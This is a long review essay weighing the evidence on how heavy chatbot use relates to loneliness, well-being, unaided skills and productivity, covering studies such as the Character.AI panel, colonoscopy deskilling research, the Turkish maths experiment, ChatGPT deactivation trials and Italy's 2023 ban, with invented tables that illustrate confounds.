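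The researchers suggest that chatbots displace time with other people. Participants who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the study measured in-person time only at the second survey, and the same results could appear if some participants' friends had moved away, leaving them with less company, lower well-being and more free time for Character.AI.

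### A chatbot whose heavier users improved more

Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*. They studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support, and used an algorithm to group its users by eight features of their behaviour. Just over half (52.2%) were "early dropouts", 25.3% were weekly users, and 16.8% had a "concentrated" pattern of use. The heaviest users were the "intensive users" (4.1%) and "power users" (1.6%).

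Only 298 people answered the depression questionnaire both at the start and three weeks later. Their symptoms fell by 0.51 standard deviations on average, and heavier users improved more. The researchers found the same pattern among 23,813 people for whom a model had predicted depression scores. Power users improved by 0.54 standard deviations and early dropouts by 0.13.

The 298 are about 0.3% of all users. If they had the same mix of behaviour as everyone else, they would include only about five power users, so the gradient across groups depends heavily on the predicted scores. Such predictions can mislead if they are based on how people write to the chatbot, since someone might learn to write more cheerfully without feeling better. People also tend to download a mental-health app when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better three weeks later without it. That could explain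 much of the average improvement, though not why heavier users improved more.

The main rival explanation for the gradient is that people keep using a chatbot when they are already getting better. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen and Hull, 2026) also lists Hull, who worked on the larger study too, as an employee of Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. The company has a commercial interest in the finding that more use brings more benefit, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

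Wolfe and colleagues warn against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement, because different outcomes were associated with different aspects of use.

### Lonely people who turn to chatbots

Repeated surveys go some way towards dealing with the possibility that loneliness leads to chatbot use. Let U₁ be a person's chatbot use at the first survey, and L₁ and L₂ their loneliness at the first and second. A simple analysis fits

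L₂ = a × L₁ + b × U₁ + e

where e is everything else that affects later loneliness. The coefficient b compares people who were equally lonely at first but used chatbots to different degrees. If heavy users are lonelier only because they were lonely to begin with, and the first survey captured that well, b will be close to zero.

This helps less than it seems to, because people often know that trouble is coming. Suppose Priya learns in March that her closest friend will move abroad in June. She starts talking to a chatbot in March and becomes lonely in June. The surveys will show her chatbot use rising before her loneliness, as they would if the chatbot had caused it. More frequent surveys might detect her worry in March, but only if they include a question about it.

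Researchers can also compare each person's use and loneliness with their own averages. This prevents lasting differences between people, such as shyness, from creating a false link between use and loneliness. A change in someone's circumstances during the study, like Priya's, can still create one.

### People who stop when they feel better

How long someone uses a chatbot can depend on how they feel along the way. In the next table, the chatbot again has no effect. Everyone starts with a loneliness score of 60. After a week, half have recovered to 40 for other reasons, and the rest stay at 60 for the whole month.

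| Who stops after the first week | Score of people who used it for 1 week | Score of people who used it for 4 weeks | What long use seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have recovered | 40 | 60 | Harm |
| People who haven't recovered | 60 | 40 | Good |

The first row is plausible for a companion app if people turn to it during a difficult period and stop using it once their social life improves. The second is plausible for a mental-health app if people who don't feel better delete it. Two chatbots that have no effect on their users could therefore produce opposite results, and the difference between the Character.AI panel and Ash results may partly reflect why people quit.

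To find out why people stopped using a chatbot, researchers need to know how they felt just before they stopped. Surveys at only the beginning and end of a study don't measure that. People who stopped using Ash early could include some who recovered in a few days and others who got nothing from it, and a questionnaire at three weeks doesn't distinguish between them. Weekly questions would help if people kept answering them after they stopped using the chatbot.

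In the Character.AI panel, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using chatbots by the second survey, but the researchers kept them in the analysis and recorded their use as zero. When they repeated the analysis with only the 331 who had continued, they got similar results. So the link between current use and lower well-being doesn't come solely from happier people having quit, though it could still come from happier people having cut down.

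### People who leave the study

The Character.AI panel lost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them, and couldn't receive an invitation. Of the roughly 478 people the researchers could still reach, about nine in ten returned.

People who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start were less likely to return to the study. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of returning were about 37% lower. The panel therefore has relatively few heavy users, which makes it harder to study what happens to them. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return.

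Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on that estimate to the main analysis. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. They used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific. This strongly predicted who returned, but people who fill in many paid surveys may be short of money or spend a lot of time at home, and either could affect well-being directly.

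With repeated measurement, researchers can see how participants who dropped out differed at the start and adjust for that, but they can't see what happened to them afterwards. If heavy users who found a new job were especially likely to both leave Prolific and stop feeling lonely, the heavy users who remained would look worse off than heavy users in general.

To join the Character.AI panel, people had to have used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots. About half had used it for over a year. Anyone who tried the service, felt worse and quit within two weeks was ineligible, so the panel can provide evidence about established users who continue, but it would miss harm that drives people away early.

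### Is there a harmful number of hours?

None of these studies identifies a number of hours at which AI use becomes harmful, and most didn't measure hours in a way that could identify one.

| Study | Measure of use | Heaviest use it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Estimated minutes a day | The top tenth of users, none averaging more than 28 minutes a day |
| Perlis and colleagues | How often people use AI | "Multiple times a day" |
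| Zhang and colleagues (panel) | A score combining time with other signs of involvement | High scores, with no fixed number of hours |
| Wolfe and colleagues | Groups based on eight features of behaviour | "Power users", defined by their overall pattern |

The OpenAI-MIT trial comes closest, because it estimated minutes, but its heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day. If ChatGPT caused the worse results in the top tenths by use, harm would begin far below the two or three hours that lawmakers have chosen for reminders. The results may instead reflect who chose to chat more, in which case they don't support a limit at any level.

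Any threshold would also depend on the outcome being measured. Companionship use might start to affect sleep, friendships and dependence at quite different numbers of hours. In the Character.AI survey, intensive use and companionship use had opposite links with well-being.

### Reminders in law

Lawmakers have nonetheless had to pick intervals for companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025.

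| | Who gets the reminder | When | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours of continuing use | They aren't communicating with a human |
| California | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | Take a break, and the chatbot isn't human |
| China (December 2025 draft) | All users | After more than two hours of continuous use | Pause |

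The New York reminder is meant to stop people forgetting what they are talking to rather than to limit exposure, so it could be justified even if three hours of use were harmless. A reminder to take a break, however, implies that long sessions are a problem. California's break reminder covers only minors, while the studies of heavier use above recruited adults or university students.

None of the three texts cites a study for its interval, and the research above gives no reason to prefer one, two or three hours. The OpenAI-MIT trial required 140 minutes in total over four weeks, which is less than a single three-hour session, so even the best-known trial offers little guidance on the effects of a session that long.

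The reminders may still be reasonable, since they are a small burden on users and a legislature may prefer to act before researchers have measured a dose-response curve. But the intervals are based on continuous use, whereas most of the findings about heavier users concern totals or habits over days and weeks. Someone who talks to a companion for one hour at a time, six times a day, could spend 42 hours a week with it without reaching the two-hour or three-hour mark. Whether that person gets a reminder would depend on how long a pause has to be before a new session begins, and neither US law defines that.

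## Do unaided skills decline with longer AI use?

Heavy AI use might also affect people's abilities. A student who gets every answer from a chatbot may never learn the method, and a doctor who relies on software to spot disease may get worse at spotting it alone. Studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how well people perform with AI, how much they learn while using it, and how well they perform once it is gone. Performance with AI is weak evidence of lasting skill.

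Doing well with AI can even be a sign of doing worse without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an AI assistant did better on a task than people without one, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the assistant. Among 97 participants, those who scored higher with AI tended to score lower alone (a correlation of −0.31). After working alone, people who had used the assistant still rated their own success higher than the others did.

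### Three reasons to do worse without AI

People who have used AI may do badly without it because they have lost a skill, never gained it, or aren't trying as hard that day. The next table uses invented test scores. In every row, AI users finish 10 points behind people who never had AI.

| What happened to the AI users | AI users before | AI users afterwards, working alone | People who never had AI, afterwards |
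|---|---|---|---|
| They lost skill | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| They missed out on learning | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| They tried less hard on the day | 60 | 50 | 60 |

Testing people before they use AI can distinguish missed learning from lost skill, because the scores of people who only missed learning don't fall. Lost skill is harder to tell from low effort. Researchers could pay people for correct answers or test them again a few days later, since effort can return immediately but a lost skill usually takes practice to rebuild.

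### School mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known classroom experiment. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

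According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as students without AI. The practice results alone would have greatly overstated how much the tutor helped students learn.

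The students seem never to have gained the skill, rather than to have lost it. They were still learning the topics, so they had little established skill to lose, and those who copied answers got less practice. Low effort on the test is a less likely explanation, because the students with the tutor also had to give up an assistant beforehand, and their scores matched those of the group without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, which could discourage them from studying more.

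The experiment lasted at most six hours, and students practiced with AI for only part of that time. It compared different kinds of help rather than different amounts, so it can't show whether a year of such practice would leave students further behind.

### Ten minutes of AI help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in adults after much less exposure. In three experiments with 1,222 people in total, they gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning. Everyone then got three final problems to do without AI. The sessions took about 13 to 15 minutes, and people could skip any problem without losing money.

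In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But much of this gap may have arisen because the researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 earlier problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from the assistant.

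Suppose AI had no effect, and 26% of each group would have failed the rule without it. The AI group would still contain about 44 of these people. If they could solve 10% of the final problems and everyone else could solve 74%, the AI group would average about 59%, almost as low as the 57% the researchers found.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment, excluding people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. They excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% compared with 77%) but remained statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% compared with 89%).

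Skipped problems make up about half of these gaps. In the second fractions experiment, the AI group skipped 3 percentage points more of the final problems than the control group and got about 3 points more of them wrong. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 7 points more and got 6 points more wrong. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the reading experiment but not in the second fractions experiment.

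Fifteen minutes of AI use is very unlikely to erase arithmetic people learned at school. The extra skipping suggests lower effort, and the extra mistakes could come from lower effort or missed practice. The test came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. This fits the pattern Shen and Tamkin found among programmers, but people again chose how to use the AI. The 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Neither of these groups used AI, so the gap probably reflects who chose to work alone, although the two groups hadn't differed significantly on the three easy questions at the start.

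### Three essays in four months

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) while they wrote essays. One group of 18 wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. After three sessions, 18 of the 54 returned for a fourth. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had used no tools now wrote with it.

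The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different electrodes are related. They also struggled to quote their own essays. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users writing alone still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. The researchers use "cognitive debt" for the costs they think build up when people rely on AI this way.

"Your Brain on ChatGPT" assigned its ChatGPT group very little AI use, only three essays, though it is often cited as evidence about long-term use because it lasted four months. The group's weaker brain connectivity while writing with AI may mean only that people do less of the work when a chatbot helps. The group also had trouble quoting from its essays, but people can't easily quote sentences they didn't write.

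Only the fourth session could show an effect that lasts after people stop using the AI, and it compared two groups totaling 18 people. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design of this kind would need about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is a demanding standard. They also point out that the study's text and discussion are inconsistent about which group quoted its essays more accurately in that session.

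The fourth session also reused earlier essay prompts, so people may have needed less effort because they knew the topic. Separating familiarity from the effect of past AI use would have required a comparison group that wrote on a familiar prompt with the same tool as before. Weaker connectivity can also reflect attention, strategy or motivation, so it isn't itself a loss of skill. The study gives some evidence of lower engagement during AI use but very little evidence that anyone became worse at writing.

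### Doctors who look for polyps

The loss of an established skill is easier to study in experts. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

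The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so a failure to learn the skill can't explain the decline. They are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI, which would be closer to reduced effort than lost skill. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were looking less carefully.

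"Exposure" in this study means the period after the centres introduced AI, so a doctor who had used it five times and one who had used it a hundred times would both count as exposed. The researchers didn't relate each doctor's results to how often that doctor had used it. They counted 734 colonoscopies with AI, an average of about 39 per doctor, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system.

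The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but the waiting-list patients could have differed in other ways. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a smaller share than they had found without AI in the earlier period, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fewer adenomas among the patients or less attentive doctors could explain this.

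Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. If its rate in the first three months was unusually high by chance, it would probably have fallen anyway.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

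| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, their results were about the same as before they had it, adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage. The 13 doctors averaged about 134 colonoscopies with AI, more than three times the Polish average, and showed no lasting loss.

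Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The experienced doctors performed their last-stage colonoscopies an average of about four months after those with AI, so a brief dip could have gone unnoticed.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average by the last stage, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

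The Norwegian study also counted procedures for each doctor, so readers can see whether the experienced doctors who used AI more lost more.

| Colonoscopies with AI | Polyps found before AI | Polyps found after AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 28.6% | 25.1% | −3.5 points |
| 260 | 29.4% | 31.3% | +1.9 points |
| 213 | 36.1% | 28.5% | −7.6 points |
| 103 | 37.3% | 38.3% | +1.0 points |
| 100 | 11.6% | 9.4% | −2.2 points |
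| 100 | 14.3% | 27.7% | +13.4 points |

The three heaviest users lost about 3 points on average and the three lightest gained about 4, but most of that gain comes from one doctor who did only 47 colonoscopies in the last stage. Six doctors are far too few to establish a dose-response relationship, and nobody randomised how many procedures each did.

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors might have improved just as much without the AI.

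### Do longer education studies find different effects?

Researchers have published a great deal about AI in education but have seldom tested its long-run effects. In a November 2026 review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected met their standard for strong causal evidence. They used a language model for the first round of screening, so they may have missed some that qualified.

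Students in these studies were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one study, students who used AI mainly to draft their essays wrote better essays with it but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. Some studies of AI as a learning aid found gains that lasted three days to a week. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains.

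One study in the review, by Rismanchian and colleagues, covers a much longer period, using 3.2 million interactions with a mathematics platform over ten years, according to *PAUSE* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the pasteable problems relative to those with graphs. Comparing the two types helps rule out general causes, such as a weaker year group. But the researchers had to infer AI use from the type of problem, so they couldn't tell whether students who used it more learned less.

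Researchers can also combine many studies in a meta-analysis and check whether the longer ones find larger effects. The most widely reported attempt, by Wang and Fan, covered 51 studies and claimed that ChatGPT greatly improves learning. It also claimed that the benefit required four to eight weeks of use, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). The journal retracted the paper because of discrepancies in the analysis. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes numerous errors that critics had found in the data taken from the original studies.

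Fan, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, combined 36 studies of university students and found an average benefit of about 0.50 standard deviations. The benefit didn't vary significantly with study length, but they split the studies into five bands, from under a week to over 15 weeks, which leaves about seven studies per band and little chance of detecting a modest difference. Of the six earlier meta-analyses they list that tested study length, three found that it mattered.

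Even a clear pattern wouldn't be a dose-response curve, because long and short studies differ in other ways. A long study is usually part of a course, with a teacher and classmates, while a short one may be a single task in a laboratory. Fan and colleagues found the largest benefits with collaborative learning. Suppose students gain 1.0 standard deviations in collaborative courses and 0.6 in others, regardless of length. If three-quarters of long studies but only a quarter of short ones are collaborative, long studies will average 0.9 and short ones 0.7, so length will seem to add 0.2 even though it has no effect. The number of weeks is also a poor guide to how much students used AI.

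More importantly, these averages combine exam scores with measures such as project quality and motivation. Fan and colleagues didn't separate tests that students took without AI from work they could do with it. The average could therefore be positive even if students produced better work but learned less.

### Getting better at using AI

Some people may gain other skills as they use AI, such as writing clearer requests or spotting mistakes. These skills may also help them learn. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the students who learned most from an AI tool were those who were better at prompting it and at filtering and checking its output. The experiment doesn't show that people gain these skills just by using AI more. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), students with more AI experience or more years of study weren't necessarily more responsible users.

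As in the studies of well-being, comparing new and long-standing users can mislead, because people who get little from AI tend to stop using it. Suppose half of new users succeed on 80% of their tasks with AI and the other half on 50%, and nobody ever improves. After six months, 90% of the successful group and 40% of the other group are still using it. New users average 65%, while those who remain average about 71%:

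(0.9 × 80 + 0.4 × 50) / (0.9 + 0.4) = 70.8.

The 6-point difference comes entirely from who stayed, though it could be mistaken for learning. Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same people over time, including those who quit. They would also need to give people the same tasks with the same model each time. Otherwise, a better model could make users look more skilled, and a move to harder tasks could hide improvement.

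People who get better at using AI may still get worse at working without it. A programmer who gets very good at directing an AI agent could complete more projects every year while forgetting how to fix a bug alone. Whether that matters depends partly on how often the programmer has to work without AI, and on whether they need that skill to notice the agent's mistakes.

### What would show a decline in skill?

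To find out whether longer AI use weakens unaided skills, researchers would need to record how much each person uses AI, test them repeatedly without it, and compare them with people who do the same work without AI. For colonoscopy, they could count each doctor's AI-assisted procedures and have doctors look for polyps in recorded videos before they start using AI and every few months afterwards. Using videos of matched difficulty would keep researchers from mistaking a change in patients for a change in skill.

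Doctors at similar centres without AI would take the same tests. If detection fell by 6 points at centres with AI and by 4 points at the others, AI would account for only 2 points of the fall. Testing doctors again after several weeks without AI, with a reward for accuracy, would help show whether they had lost the skill or had only stopped looking as hard.

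## What does taking AI away reveal?

The studies of unaided skill removed AI for a test or a stretch of work. Researchers can also remove it for days or weeks to see what changes in the rest of people's lives. A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop using a technology for a time.

An experiment that gives people AI works best if they have never used it, but it then shows only what happens to new users. People who have never used AI are also becoming rare, and those who still avoid it may differ from everyone else. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), the researcher Dora Zhao explains that AI assistants were already common when the team planned its trial. The team therefore chose to study "sustained usage" by taking AI away.

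The method of taking a technology away to study its effects comes from research on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those people knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being, and they kept using Facebook less after the trial ended. During the trial, they spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. The effect of removing a technology therefore includes the effect of whatever people do instead.

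### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and paid them to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Asking the comparison group to stop for a day made the study's purpose harder to guess, and the researchers hoped it would also keep dropout similar in the two groups.

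People in the two-week group had an extra fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and they also saw others in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10). Their emotional state, general well-being and working hours did not clearly change. When asked how the break had affected their social lives, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

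Two weeks after the break, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the effect grew, because the margins of error overlap widely. It's also unclear how much the two-week group had resumed using AI. They reported spending much less time on it than the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. If they had fully resumed, the break must have had some lasting effect, such as a renewed friendship. If they were still using less AI, that may be why they were less lonely.

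### How far to trust the result

In the two-week group, 85.9% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The bonus for keeping to the break may explain the difference, since it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

If stopping has no effect on most people, and those who quit the two-week group did so because they felt lonelier without AI, they would have had to end up about 0.7 standard deviations lonelier than those who stayed to produce the whole result. This is because they made up 14.1% of the group (0.141 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10). That is a large difference, but a difference of only about 0.1 would have been enough to hide a result that wasn't statistically significant. The calculation is rough because the main analysis also uses surveys that people answered before they quit.

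Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% kept to the break. The others made the difference between the groups smaller, and researchers can correct for this under certain assumptions. The true number of lapses may be higher, because the extension couldn't detect someone using another company's app on a phone.

Participants also knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. The $80 could have cheered them up, although their emotional state didn't improve.

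Dolan notes that the researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times what they found. Judging by the published p-value, the estimate had to be at least about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.05, any significant result from this trial would overstate it.

The trial found a link with tenure but not with daily minutes. Participants reported both themselves, and they probably remembered roughly when they opened an account better than how long they chatted each day. Random errors in the reported minutes would make any link with them look weaker, so the trial is only weak evidence that daily minutes don't matter.

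### What two doses say about the curve

If the dose is the number of days without AI, the trial compares a dose of 14 with a dose of 1. One day off probably has little effect two weeks later, so this is close to comparing 14 days with none. But many dose-response curves could produce the same difference, as these invented figures show.

| How loneliness responds | Fall after 1 day without AI | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 28 days |
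|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Quickly, then no further | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only after the first week | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

All three curves give a difference of 0.10 between the two groups, but they make very different predictions for a month without AI.

The surveys during the break give a little evidence about how quickly the effects appeared. The gap in daily time spent socialising widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day, so that change seems to have built up gradually. The published effect on loneliness, 0.10, is an average over four surveys taken roughly 3, 7, 10 and 14 days into the break. If loneliness fell steadily, the effect on day 14 would be about 1.6 times that average, or 0.16. Zhao and colleagues got a similar estimate to the published one from the final survey alone, but a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish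 0.10 from 0.16.

The trial also doesn't show what would happen if people halved their use. Someone who keeps using AI for work but stops asking it for recipes might get most of the social benefit, or none of it.

### Why stopping may not mirror starting

Stopping AI reduces people's loneliness by as much as starting increased it only if they return to how they were before they started. Suppose, with invented scores, that a group averages 40 on a loneliness scale before using AI and 45 after a year of use, and that AI caused the whole rise.

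| What happens when they stop | Loneliness after two weeks without AI | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| They return to their old routines | 40 | −5 |
| They have lost touch with the friends they used to ask for help | 44 | −1 |
| They miss AI and fall behind with their work | 47 | +2 |
| They make a special effort to see people | 37 | −8 |

Starting to use AI had the same effect in every row, but the effect of stopping ranged from −8 to +2. Habits can have a similar influence, because someone used to solving problems alone may keep doing so without AI.

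If people lose skills while using AI, taking it away can hurt their performance more than adopting it helped. Suppose a programmer took 60 minutes to fix a bug before using AI and takes 20 with it, but has forgotten so much that fixing one alone would now take 120. Adopting AI saved 40 minutes per bug, but losing it would add 100.

Some effects of using AI may last longer than others after it is taken away. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes a seven-day experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 61 university students to do creative tasks alone or with ChatGPT. It reports that the creativity of students who had used ChatGPT returned to its earlier level once they lost access, but their ideas remained more alike.

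The first few days without AI may also be unusual. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to avoid chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. The participants were frustrated, underestimated how long tasks would take and accepted lower standards in their writing. One put off tasks until the study was over. Participants felt they were burdening other people by asking for help, though two found that help more useful than AI's.

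Ten people are too few to show how common these reactions are, but postponed work is a problem for a short trial. People who put off difficult tasks for two weeks have more time for friends, and they may have less than usual when the tasks come due. Zhao and colleagues found no clear change in working hours, which is some evidence against this explanation, but people could have worked the same hours and got less done.

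### Bans and outages

Bans and outages sometimes take AI away from everyone at once. Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for four weeks in April 2023. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared software developers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site for sharing code. During the ban, the Italians' output of new projects and code changes was 6.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, and it returned to normal afterwards.

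This is an average over all the Italian developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been using it and the ban affected nobody else, the fall among users would have been about 19%.

The least experienced quarter of developers produced 15.2% less during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues say these developers did not fully recover in the following four weeks, but their output by then was not significantly different from its level before the ban.

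The number of reviews, bug reports and discussions by developers didn't change significantly during the ban, but was 9.6% higher after the ban than before. Developers had access to ChatGPT in both of those periods, so it is doubtful that the rise was a benefit of access, as Bonabi and colleagues treat it. Only one of the four weeks after the ban was significantly higher on its own, so the rise may have had little to do with ChatGPT.

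Another study of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), found almost the opposite for inexperienced developers. It compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of the ban. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two days, and the effect then shrank. Experienced developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.

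One possible explanation is that beginners briefly did better without ChatGPT's mistakes, then struggled as harder problems came up. But Bonabi and colleagues also found that overall output fell in the first week, so the difference in study length can't easily explain the whole disagreement. The two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they did.

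Researchers also can't be sure how many people a ban stops from using AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians quickly turned to software that hides a user's location. Any developers who kept using ChatGPT this way would make the ban's effect look smaller.

A ban also differs from a deactivation experiment because it affects people's colleagues. In the Stanford-led trial, someone who gave up ChatGPT could ask a friend who still had it. During a ban, the friend has also lost it and may be more willing to talk or too busy to help.

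Outages are even shorter. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* describes research by Cheng Qiang and colleagues on eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, during which trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average. This suggests that some traders were already relying on ChatGPT, unless the outages happened to fall at quiet times. The drop doesn't show what traders would do without ChatGPT for a month. They can wait out an outage of a few hours, but over a month they would have to find another tool or read company reports unaided.

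### When people refuse to give up AI

Deactivation experiments avoid the shortage of new users, but they need existing users who are willing to stop. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lack of willing participants undermined an experiment at METR. In early 2025, METR had found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

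The raw results suggested that AI now saved time. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first study, and 4% less among the 47 new ones, but both margins of error included zero. METR concluded that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

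METR had also cut hourly pay from $150 to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Timing the work had become harder too, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose AI initially saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 20% on the rest, and the developer submits them all. The experiment will find an average saving of 15%. A year later, AI still saves 10% on the first half but now saves 60% on the second, so the true average is 35%. If the developer now holds back all the tasks in the second half, the experiment will find a saving of only 10%, even though the true saving has more than doubled. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, so its own error is probably less extreme.

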